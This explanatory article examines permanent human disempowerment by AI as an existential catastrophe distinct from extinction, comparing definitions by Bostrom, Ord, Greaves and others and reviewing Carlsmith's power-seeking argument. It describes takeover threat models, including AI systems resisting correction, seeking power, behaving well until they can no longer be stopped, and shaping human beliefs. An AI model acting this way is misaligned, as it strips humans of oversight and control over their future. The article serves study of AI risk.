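# Permanent human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe without extinction

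## What permanent human disempowerment means

Permanent human disempowerment is a condition in which humans survive but collectively lose, and never regain, the ability to influence how the world runs or where it goes. For example, several billion people might be alive in the year 2300, eating well, getting medical care and raising children. AI systems would run the power stations, factories, laboratories and armies, and would decide what happens next, on Earth and beyond. People could still vote, strike, riot or go to court, but nothing they or their descendants did would change any important decision.

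Permanent human disempowerment doesn't require anyone to die, but many writers on AI risk class it with human extinction as an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI could gradually displace humans from the economy, culture and the state until their loss of influence is effectively irreversible, and they call that an existential catastrophe without qualification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and notes that it need not begin with an acute disaster.

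### Dying, having a bad future and losing control

Public discussion of AI risk tends to blur the difference between everyone dying, the future going badly and humans losing control. For example, the slang term p(doom) means a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but people define the catastrophe differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so two people who both say 20% may be estimating the probability of different outcomes.

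Research has also combined disempowerment with extinction. AI Impacts, a project that polls AI researchers, asked them for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them put it at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. That figure doesn't show how much of the probability respondents assigned to extinction.

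Extinction risk is the chance that everyone dies, while existential risk is the broader chance that the future goes permanently and drastically wrong, whether or not anyone dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk, in *Existential Risks* (2002), covers both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent, drastic reduction in what it could become. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends saying "extinction" when that is what one means, advice that people often ignore.

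Humanity could also lose control through an AI takeover, in which AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping humans come to govern the world. A takeover need not involve killing, and the resulting world need not be objectively terrible, since the AI systems might happen to build something decent. But humanity would no longer have a say over its own destiny, and the odds of a good outcome look poor.

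Humans could disappear as a biological species because their descendants had evolved into something else. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sees no cause for concern in that alone. This is one reason Bostrom and others use "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, including descendants who aren't biologically human. A future can also be dreadful even if humans control it. Greaves's example is a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery.

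In other cases, the species survives, but humans lose control and the future is nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI disempowers humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. The comparison is useful because people mostly wish pandas well, yet pandas have no part in the human decisions on which their survival depends.

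The death toll is therefore a poor guide to whether humanity has been permanently disempowered. A pandemic that killed half of humanity and left the other half free to rebuild would be one of the worst events in history, but the survivors would still decide what came next, which the comfortable people of 2300 cannot do.

### How humans could lose their influence

Many accounts begin with misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Most misalignment is a nuisance that engineers can fix. It threatens humanity's position when the system is powerful enough to stop engineers from fixing it. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. People trying to correct a superintelligence would have to outplan a system that plans better than they do.

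Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence without a contest for control or any AI system planning a takeover. At present, economies and governments have to respond to some extent to what people want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need their work. A state that depends on human taxpayers, clerks and soldiers can't ignore all of them for long. If AI does the work and the thinking, that dependence fades, along with the influence it gave people. These losses can also reinforce one another, because wealth shapes culture and politics, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend.

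Either route matters far more if it ends in lock-in, the point after which nobody can realistically change a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution. "Permanent" here means lasting for all or almost all of the time that humans or their descendants could have existed. Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as an "endurable" risk, because humanity could eventually recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly describes disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence and the means of restoring it. A population that can't vote this year but could still organise, or wait for a regime to weaken, has lost a great deal but is not permanently disempowered.

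The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts it at about 4 billion galaxies, so a humanity that kept only the Milky Way would hold just one of them.

Since nobody knows which future would follow a takeover, comparisons usually use expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a permanent loss that kills nobody can outweigh a small risk of human extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the undamaged future is worth 100 and extinction is worth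 zero, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it.

### Whose influence, and over what

"Losing control" has no clear meaning until someone specifies who loses it and over what. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize much of the literature for skipping this step. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and add that it varies with who holds it and the level of the goal. For example, a person may have full control over what they eat for dinner but none over foreign policy.

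They also separate control over AI systems from control over the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. Losing the first doesn't always mean losing the second, though writers often assume it does. An AI system might escape its operators and do little harm. Conversely, Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. If AI-driven failures wrecked the institutions through which people act together, no one, human or AI, would be able to steer events.

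Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, divides up the human side of the loss:

- **Domination**: AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans, in the sense that they can get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't.
- **Incapacitation**: people lose the power to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social ties.
- **Disenfranchisement**: humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

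The word "illegitimate" matters in the case of domination because power over humans is not enough by itself to disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent to the coach's power and it serves their interests, so it would be odd to call them disempowered.

Permanent human disempowerment, as meant here, is mainly disenfranchisement. The people of 2300 are fully disenfranchised. They probably live under domination too, because the AI systems could order them around at will, but they suffer little incapacitation, since their daily lives go well.

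Disenfranchisement is also a collective loss, distinct from the powerlessness of individuals. One voter among a hundred million has almost no influence on a national election, yet the hundred million together choose the government. Bales reserves the term for a world in which no process with humans at its centre shapes civilisation, and he explicitly counts the whims of a single human dictator as a human-centred process. Under a dictator, then, everyone else may be powerless while humanity as a species still shapes civilisation. Many people would consider that a very limited form of human control, and Bales himself mentions a small group seizing power with the help of AI as a different way in which most humans could end up disempowered. Such a seizure raises many of the same worries about permanence, although it isn't rule by AI.

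In the reverse case, individuals could keep a great deal of say over where they live, whom they marry and what their town council does, while humanity as a whole had none over the direction of civilisation. Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and governs itself well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. He counts this as disenfranchisement because humans have no part in events at the largest scale. He grants that some would not call it disempowerment, and leaves the question partly open because the choice of word depends on how bad one thinks the situation is.

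Humanity's influence and its welfare can also vary independently. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a permanently powerless humanity with a good quality of life is a likely result of current AI development, because AI systems with even a slight regard for humans could keep them comfortable using very few resources. Conversely, people who govern themselves can make themselves miserable. One of Greaves's examples is climate change so extreme that it permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Humans in such a world might keep all their political power but be able to do very little with it.

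Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose that AI systems do whatever humans ask, but have spent decades shaping what humans believe and want, so that the AI systems have in effect chosen the requests. Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. The case shows that working elections are weak evidence of human influence if nobody knows where the voters' wishes came from.

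### Why list it beside extinction?

*Levels of Doom* lists disempowerment and extinction as separate levels, with disempowerment between extinction and eutopia, a future that goes extremely well. Putting the two on one list can seem perverse at first, because extinction leaves nobody alive, while the world of 2300 has billions of people, many of them content.

The case for putting extinction and permanent disempowerment on a single list depends on how much of the loss lies in the long-term future. Greaves observes that when people classify extinction or a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe, they are thinking mainly of its effects across the whole of the future, and much less of the harm within the event itself. On this reasoning, both extinction and disempowerment could mean the loss of an enormous future. If the alternative was a flourishing civilisation across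 billions of galaxies, the survival of a few billion comfortable people on one planet reduces that loss only slightly. Whether those people should count for more than this is disputed.

Some of the resistance is to the word "existential", which suggests that something stops existing, while humanity still exists in the world of 2300. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint but notes the possible reply that a flourishing human future has stopped existing.

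A deeper objection is that human control and a good future are different things. Greaves argues that if another kind of being replaced humans as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the newcomers were intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). She adds in a footnote that even AI systems with no experiences of their own might fill the future with other beings whose lives go well. If she is right, the fact that AI systems rule does not show that most of the future's value has been lost, because that also depends on what they do.

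People who call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe may be making one or both of two claims. The first is a prediction that rulers who don't share human values are unlikely to produce much of value by accident. The second is that human self-government is itself a large part of what makes the future worth having. Proof that the AI rulers were wise and kind would give someone who held only the first claim a reason to stop calling disempowerment an existential catastrophe, but it would do much less to persuade someone who thinks humans ought to decide for themselves.

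## How definitions of existential catastrophe treat humans who survive without influence

Whether a comfortable but powerless humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Under most published definitions, it depends on what the ruling AI systems do with the rest of the universe. In two imagined cases, humans live on Earth like the people of 2300, comfortable but permanently without influence. In case A, the AI systems spread across the reachable galaxies and fill them with things of no value, such as factories that build more factories, with nobody there to enjoy or suffer anything. In case B, the AI systems build a civilisation nearly as good as the best one humans could have hoped for, full of beings whose lives go well, but humans have no part in it. The humans on Earth might not be able to tell which case they were in.

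### Definitions by lost potential

Bostrom's original definition, in *Existential Risks*, covers disasters that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. He sorted these disasters into four groups. In a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life from Earth. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, his term for a far more capable successor. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything worth having.

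A badly programmed superintelligence could cause a bang by annihilating humankind, or a shriek by taking over and carrying out the faulty goals people gave it. Case A is a shriek, but Case B isn't if what the AI systems build is desirable. Bostrom conceded that nobody can identify shrieks without first knowing what is desirable.

A passage in the same paper comes closer to treating the loss of self-government as a catastrophe in itself. Bostrom calls a harm "terminal" if it kills its victims or irreversibly cripples them, greatly reducing their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. His examples include life imprisonment and the permanent enslavement of a people. Humans in case B who aspired to run the world's affairs would arguably be crippled in this sense, whatever the AI systems had built elsewhere. But the formal definition refers to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent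 life, not to anyone's aspirations.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the non-extinction half of the definition as the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He also replaced the four groups with classes built around technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly reach:

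- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off far below the maximum.
- Flawed realization: humanity gets there, but the result is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

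A takeover by highly capable AI systems fits most naturally under flawed realization. Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw afterwards, and "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the possible value is ever realized. In one of his examples, which is very close to case A, machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, so the future is rich and capable but contains nobody who matters morally. Case A differs only in that a few billion conscious humans remain on one planet.

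Bostrom regards all four classes as comparably serious, but extinction and stagnation are descriptive classes, so an observer could establish either without making a value judgement. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would rate as fairly benign. Flawed realization is an evaluative class. Unlike with extinction, anyone who classifies an AI takeover this way must argue that the resulting future is far worse than it could have been.

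The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). In *The Precipice* (2020), he groups these catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

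Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into three kinds by how many of the people living in them want them; the examples here come from the EA Forum's page on the subject. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system. In a simplified example, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules, and every citizen hates this but none dares to stop first. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, like the regime in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the system, as in a society that happily hands everything over to machines that turn out to feel nothing.

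Case A could be any of these. If humans drifted into it through the gradual displacement Kulveit and colleagues describe, perhaps nobody wanted it. If AI systems keep humans powerless against their will, it is enforced, and if the humans are content with kindly rulers, it is desired. Their contentment wouldn't stop it from being an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. He argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then merely freezing the present state would be an existential catastrophe, and he compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the parents may have locked in a terrible loss.

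### Definitions by lost value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) described a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it, but it also seems odd to say that the regime permanently destroyed humanity's potential if humanity later escapes. They concluded that potential isn't all-or-nothing and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world.

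Readers objected in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* that this makes the definition depend entirely on what "value" means. One commenter pointed out that for Christians, irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would then be an existential catastrophe. One of the report's authors answered that the subjectivity was deliberate. Another commenter complained that a small chance of something enormously good can dominate an expected value, so that merely losing the chance would count as a catastrophe. The reply was that this is intended, and that the concept should cover getting stuck on a path that stops further progress even if billions of people go on to lead good lives, which is almost exactly the situation of the people of 2300.

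Greaves compares a wider range of candidate definitions. She begins with the extinction of the human species, then improves this to the extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Neither version counts case A or case B as a catastrophe, because humans survive in both. She finds extinction a useful concept but too narrow, because people who study these risks worry just as much about some futures with survivors.

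Her next candidate definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because this is a difference between two outcomes, she doesn't have to define a future of "zero value". The measure excludes value that doesn't depend on humanity's survival, such as the pleasures of distant aliens, but includes the AI civilisation in case B, because nobody would build it if humans died out today.

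The drawback of defining existential catastrophe by the value actually lost is that this loss is visible only in hindsight, and tiny acts can have huge effects. Suppose that helping a stranger across the road changes who is later born, and that one of those people founds a permanent tyranny. Helping the stranger would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could accept this implication, though it is counterintuitive.

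Expected value avoids the problem, because nobody could have predicted the tyranny. Greaves's test for an event C is:

E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X))

E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than a fraction α of the drop that immediate, painless extinction would cause. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says 50% would also be reasonable.

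Suppose E(now) is 100 and E(X) is 0. If case A has a value of 1, which comes from the comfortable humans on Earth, the drop is 99 and the event counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If case B has a value of 80, the drop is 20 and the event counts at neither.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, while Greaves prefers those that the available evidence supports. She also distinguishes events that cause a loss from events that only reveal one. A telegram reporting a lost battle makes everyone expect a worse end to the war, but the battle caused the damage. E(C) therefore has to reflect what C would bring about, not what people would infer from hearing of it. To do this, she uses an operation called counterfactual imaging.

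Greaves then considers three precise definitions of "potential". The first is the value of the best future that remains possible. She rejects it because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, so no event would destroy any potential. Even an extinct humanity could in principle reappear through a very unlikely quantum fluctuation. The second is expected value, assuming humanity acts as well as it can from now on. She rejects this too, since many catastrophes are catastrophic precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well. The third is ordinary expected value, and she concludes that definitions by potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions by expected value. Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential.

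The table shows how each definition classifies the two cases. The last row adds a definition that none of these writers proposes. Under it, an existential catastrophe is any event after which humans can never again collectively influence how the world is run.

| Definition | Case A: AI systems create nothing of value | Case B: AI systems create a great civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Existential Risks*: potential permanently and drastically curtailed | Yes, a shriek | No |
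| Bostrom in 2013: potential for desirable development destroyed | Yes, flawed realization | No |
| Ord: long-term potential destroyed | Yes, unrecoverable dystopia | No if the AI systems are moral agents, otherwise unclear |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord: large fraction of expected value lost | Yes | No |
| Greaves: extinction, in either version | No | No |
| Greaves: large fraction of value actually lost | Yes | No |
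| Greaves: expected value, with α at 90% or 50% | Yes | No |
| Potential as the best future still possible | No | No |
| Potential as expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | Yes if "humanity" means humans, no if it includes the AI systems | No |
| Loss of human self-government | Yes | Yes |

### What the broad sense of "humanity" does

The humans' situation is the same in both columns, but most of the definitions classify the two cases differently. This is partly because the value-based definitions count value wherever it occurs, and partly because of the broad sense of "humanity".

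Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. AI systems that run the world would easily qualify. He defines humanity this broadly because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what is worth caring about, and he suggests that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology could be an existential catastrophe. He adds that a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines would already count as technologically mature.

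Together, these definitions imply that an AI takeover can be the event by which "humanity" reaches technological maturity, even though humans lose control of everything. This also explains why Bostrom classifies the replacement of biological intelligence by unconscious machines as flawed realization rather than human extinction. The verdict on case B can therefore depend on what "humanity" means. If it meant *Homo sapiens*, cases A and B would both arguably be permanent stagnation, since humans would survive without ever gaining mature technology of their own.

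Ord and Greaves also use "humanity" broadly, but with different conditions for inclusion. Ord treats humans as central because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and he extends the term to any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. Greaves's criteria are intelligence and sentience. A highly intelligent AI system that was not sentient and did not respond to moral reasons would therefore belong to "humanity" for Bostrom but not for Ord or Greaves.

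For Greaves this makes little difference in case B, because her preferred definition depends on how much value exists, not on who creates it. It could matter a good deal for Ord, who thinks of humanity's potential as what humans can achieve through their combined actions. If the builders in case B aren't moral agents, it is hard to see their civilisation as humanity's achievement.

### Disempowerment as evidence

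Under most of these definitions, human disempowerment is evidence of an existential catastrophe but not part of what the term means. The strength of that evidence depends on what AI rulers would probably do.

If, with the same numbers, a coming takeover will lead either to case A, worth 1, or to case B, worth 80, then a 5% chance of case B gives the takeover an expected value of about 5. The loss of about 95 passes Greaves's test even at the 90% threshold. The loss no longer passes at that threshold once the chance of case B exceeds about 11%, or at the 50% threshold once the chance exceeds about 62%. Two people could therefore agree about everything that will happen to the humans and still disagree about whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because one is more hopeful about what AI systems would value.

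Human control can still matter a great deal as a means under a value-based definition. Bostrom argues that present-day ideas of value may well be confused, so people should preserve and improve their ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it. Humans without influence can't steer the future or correct their rulers if those rulers turn out to be wrong. Ord made a related point in an interview with Andy Fitch, saying that humans control their destiny in a way that chimpanzees don't, which lets them determine whether they fulfil their potential, and that advanced AI might take that position from them. In both arguments control is valuable because of what humans could do with it, and a sceptic could answer that in case B the AI systems have already done what humans would have used control to do.

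### A definition built on self-government

If the definition included the loss of human influence, whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe would no longer depend on AI values. Cases A and B would both count, and so would extinction, because it also ends human influence.

Such a definition would also be mostly descriptive. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both seen possible advantages in a descriptive definition. One likely advantage is that some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language. She isn't persuaded that the advantages justify a change. She accepts that replacing evaluative words with a description can focus attention on the cases that matter most, but also that it narrows the concept and builds in the beliefs of whoever wrote the description. A self-government definition would build in the belief that the cases that matter are those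 in which humans lose influence.

That belief fits awkwardly with permanent global tyranny run by humans, which all these writers treat as a standard example of an existential catastrophe. Bales counts even a lone dictator's whims as a human-centred process, so humans as a species would still be shaping the world. To include the tyranny, the definition would have to require broad participation, not just influence by at least one human. It would also exclude a case in which humanity governed itself freely but locked in a miserable future through its own bad decisions.

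In the discussion of the 2015 report, a commenter credited Daniel Dewey with suggesting that existential risk is a reduction in the number of options available. That might avoid the problem above, since humans in cases A and B have far fewer options than they might have had. The commenter doubted the definition would work, because an objective count of options seemed likely to become a count of particles, energy and possible arrangements of matter, which nobody cares about for its own sake.

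Someone who thinks that case B is a catastrophe could also keep a value-based definition and count human self-government as valuable. Greaves allows that a sufficiently large loss of something other than welfare could count as a catastrophe. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the human future as a vast shared project that deserves loyalty. Adams thought that the shape of that history matters, as well as how well people live at any given time.

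Suppose the civilisation in case B supplies everything of value except human self-government. The loss then meets Greaves's test only if self-government accounts for more than half of the future's expected value, or more than nine tenths at the stricter threshold. This is a strong claim, since a person could care deeply about human self-government and still hesitate to rank it above the welfare of everyone in billions of galaxies.

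### How much has to be lost

The published thresholds are vague and differ slightly. Bostrom writes of "drastic" destruction and of a future that realises only a small part of the possible value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write of losing "a large fraction". Ord says that the greater part of humanity's potential must be gone and that very little can remain. A 60% loss would meet only the first of Ord's conditions, and it would pass Greaves's test if the threshold were 50% but not if it were 90%. Greaves thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept is vague.

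*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes amending Ord's definition to require the loss of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. Smaller lasting losses would be "non-existential trajectory changes", which may still be extremely important.

The exact threshold would hardly matter if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls the dichotomous view. The paper argues against this view as part of its critique of Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which recommends maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If futures instead vary widely in value, many will lie near the threshold. An AI civilisation worth 30 on the scale used above would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at 90%, and the classification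 can similarly depend on the threshold if humans keep only a small share of the universe's resources.

Definitions also differ in what they measure the loss against. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares the outcome with the most optimistic future humanity could reach, while theirs compares it with the expected value of the future, an average over what might happen. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000, but so much could go wrong that the expected value is only 100. Permanent AI rule worth 150 might well be a flawed realization by Bostrom's standard, since it falls 85% short of the best future, but it would be a gain by the expected-value standard.

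Measuring against the best possible future also makes it unclear whether many pleasant futures count as catastrophes, including ones that humans run themselves. The EA Forum page notes that, on classical utilitarianism, a world that permanently gave everyone the quality of life of today's most privileged people might count as a dystopia, because so much more was attainable. *No easy eutopia* defends a related view, on which many futures that most people would find wonderful are worth less than 60% of the best one. If that view is correct, a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of one of those futures. A definition that measures loss this way needs a high threshold, or it will count many futures that most people would be delighted to get as catastrophes.

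Measuring against expected value also has the odd consequence that a takeover may not count as an existential catastrophe if people already expected it. This follows from a simple model in Greaves's paper. Suppose that a future under human control is worth 100, case A is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, and that case A is already 99% likely and human control 1% likely. The expected value of the future is then 1.99. When the takeover in case A happens, the expected value falls to 1. This drop of 0.99 is slightly less than half the drop extinction would have caused, so the takeover doesn't qualify even at the 50% threshold. The problem is worse after the takeover, because the expected value doesn't fall any further for people who already know that humans have lost control.

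Greaves answers the problem of events already known by allowing the classification to be relative to a time. A person in 2300 can ask whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe given the evidence available before it happened, or before it was settled that it would happen. This also works for a nearly inevitable takeover, if the chosen time is early enough.

### When extinction is a poor yardstick

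Greaves's test measures events against the badness of extinction, so the events it identifies are very bad only if extinction is very bad. She assumes that it is, for simplicity, and notes that this is controversial. On a total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, premature extinction is an immense loss. "Person-affecting" views, which tie the badness of an outcome to its effects on particular people, have much less clear implications. Extinction may not be bad at all on views that put far more weight on preventing suffering than on creating happiness, and some philosophers think that humans harm other animals so much that early extinction would be an improvement.

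The definition goes wrong when extinction would be a small loss or an improvement. If extinction would reduce value by only 2 units, then with α at 50% any event that reduces it by more than 1 unit counts as an existential catastrophe. If the future is worth −10 and extinction 0, the right side of the inequality becomes −5 with the same α. An event that changes nothing causes a drop of zero, which is more than −5, so every harmless event counts as an existential catastrophe.

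People who don't think extinction is very bad may still want a concept of existential catastrophe, and Greaves expects them to count at least some non-extinction outcomes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. They would need a different measure of loss. For someone who doubts that extinction is very bad because humans harm animals, she suggests counting only the value of human lives and comparing any loss of that value with the loss extinction would cause. On that measure, the billions of flourishing non-human beings in case B would no longer offset what humans had lost.

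## Why arguments about power-seeking AI end in disempowerment and not in extinction

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets out an argument that both supporters and critics have used as a starting point. It ends with two separate claims, neither of which specifies whether anyone dies: that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

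### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people.

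The table gives his 2021 estimates for the period up to 2070. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
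| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

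Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. He doesn't trust the exact figure much. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also worries that a long list of premises pushes the total down, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. A version with three premises also came to about 5%, but this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

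In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% but left the separate figures in the report unchanged. If APS systems are feasible and companies want to build them, the report's figures for the other four premises multiply to about 10%. Carlsmith restated the argument in 2025 with the same six premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a philosopher's critique of the case for expecting AI systems to seek power, mainly addresses that version.

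Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that AI systems that cause a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity, because the gap between the two is so large. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Frightening incidents could also lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But warnings don't always work. Climate change is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. A capable AI system might also learn to behave well until it could no longer be stopped, so incidents would become rarer as the danger grew.

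### Why killing everyone is a further step

Power helps with almost any aim. An AI system with a long-term project can usually do more of it with extra money, computers and factories, and can't continue if somebody switches it off. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means. It lets Carlsmith predict a struggle for power without knowing what the AI systems will want. He can't predict human extinction in the same way, because killing everyone is useful for a narrower range of aims.

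Carlsmith notes that an AI system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Developers might also remove its willingness to harm people directly but fail to remove its tendency to seek power. Many competing AI systems could also disempower humans without any one of them ruling the world, just as chimpanzees have no say in human affairs even though no single human institution governs the planet.

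Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how a takeover could lead to mass death. AI systems might kill people to gain or keep power. They might expand industry so fast that it destroys the conditions people need to live, and decide that protecting people isn't worth the effort. Or they might want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, perhaps because training gave the AI systems a strange preference about humans.

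The notes put the probability of extinction within 300 years of a takeover at about 25%, and estimate that about half of the people then alive would die on average. Industrial expansion accounts for roughly 15 percentage points of the extinction risk, the struggle for power for 5, and a wish to kill or alter humans for 4. The notes present these figures as rough guesses. In this estimate, most of the extinction risk comes from AI systems that have already taken control and don't care enough to leave humans room to live, rather than from the threat humans pose to those systems.

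AI systems with no reason to preserve humans might cause extinction without deciding to kill anyone, simply by building over the planet. Human survival depends on their having some reason to preserve us, even a weak one, and people disagree about how likely they are to have one. The notes suggest about 85%, while a reader who replied would go no higher than 10 to 15%.

Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues for disempowerment in five steps: by 2100, humans will be able to build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity; they will build them; some of these systems will be misaligned; some of the misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity; and they will succeed. Each step builds on the one before, and the conclusion is true if every step is. Unlike most writers, Dung counts extinction as a form of permanent disempowerment, and he thinks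 it is the most likely form. But his argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely, so someone who rejects that view can still accept that humans will lose control.

In an online discussion of the paper, Dung conceded that he could have explained "disempowerment" more clearly. He mainly meant extinction or perpetual oppression, and he agreed that someone who expects AI systems to compromise with humans should consider a milder loss of power much more likely than either. A commenter suggested expecting compromise because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would, and because economic models of war imply that even parties with completely different aims will normally prefer to bargain.

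Another commenter replied that humans would have no good way to tell whether AI systems would keep a deal once they became stronger. He expected humans who accepted peace to lose what they had anyway, all at once or gradually through persuasion, blackmail and theft. If that is right, bargaining might save many lives but still leave humans with no influence. The economic case for peace is a much better argument against extinction than against disempowerment.

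### Is losing power this way a catastrophe?

The argument needs one more premise to get from a loss of power to an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) also lists "permanent human disempowerment" and "existential catastrophe" as separate claims. Carlsmith puts the probability that the first leads to the second at 95%, but says he hasn't thought about it very much. Only a much lower probability would change his total substantially; at 50%, the total would be 2.7%.

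Carlsmith restricts the premise to disempowerment that is "permanent and unintentional". A temporary loss of power might leave humanity's long-term prospects largely intact. An intentional one might even be right, in his view, because AI systems could turn out to be conscious and have fair claims to political rights. He doesn't assume that humans have a deep right to rule the systems they build. He wants to avoid losing control before people understand their options well enough to choose among them.

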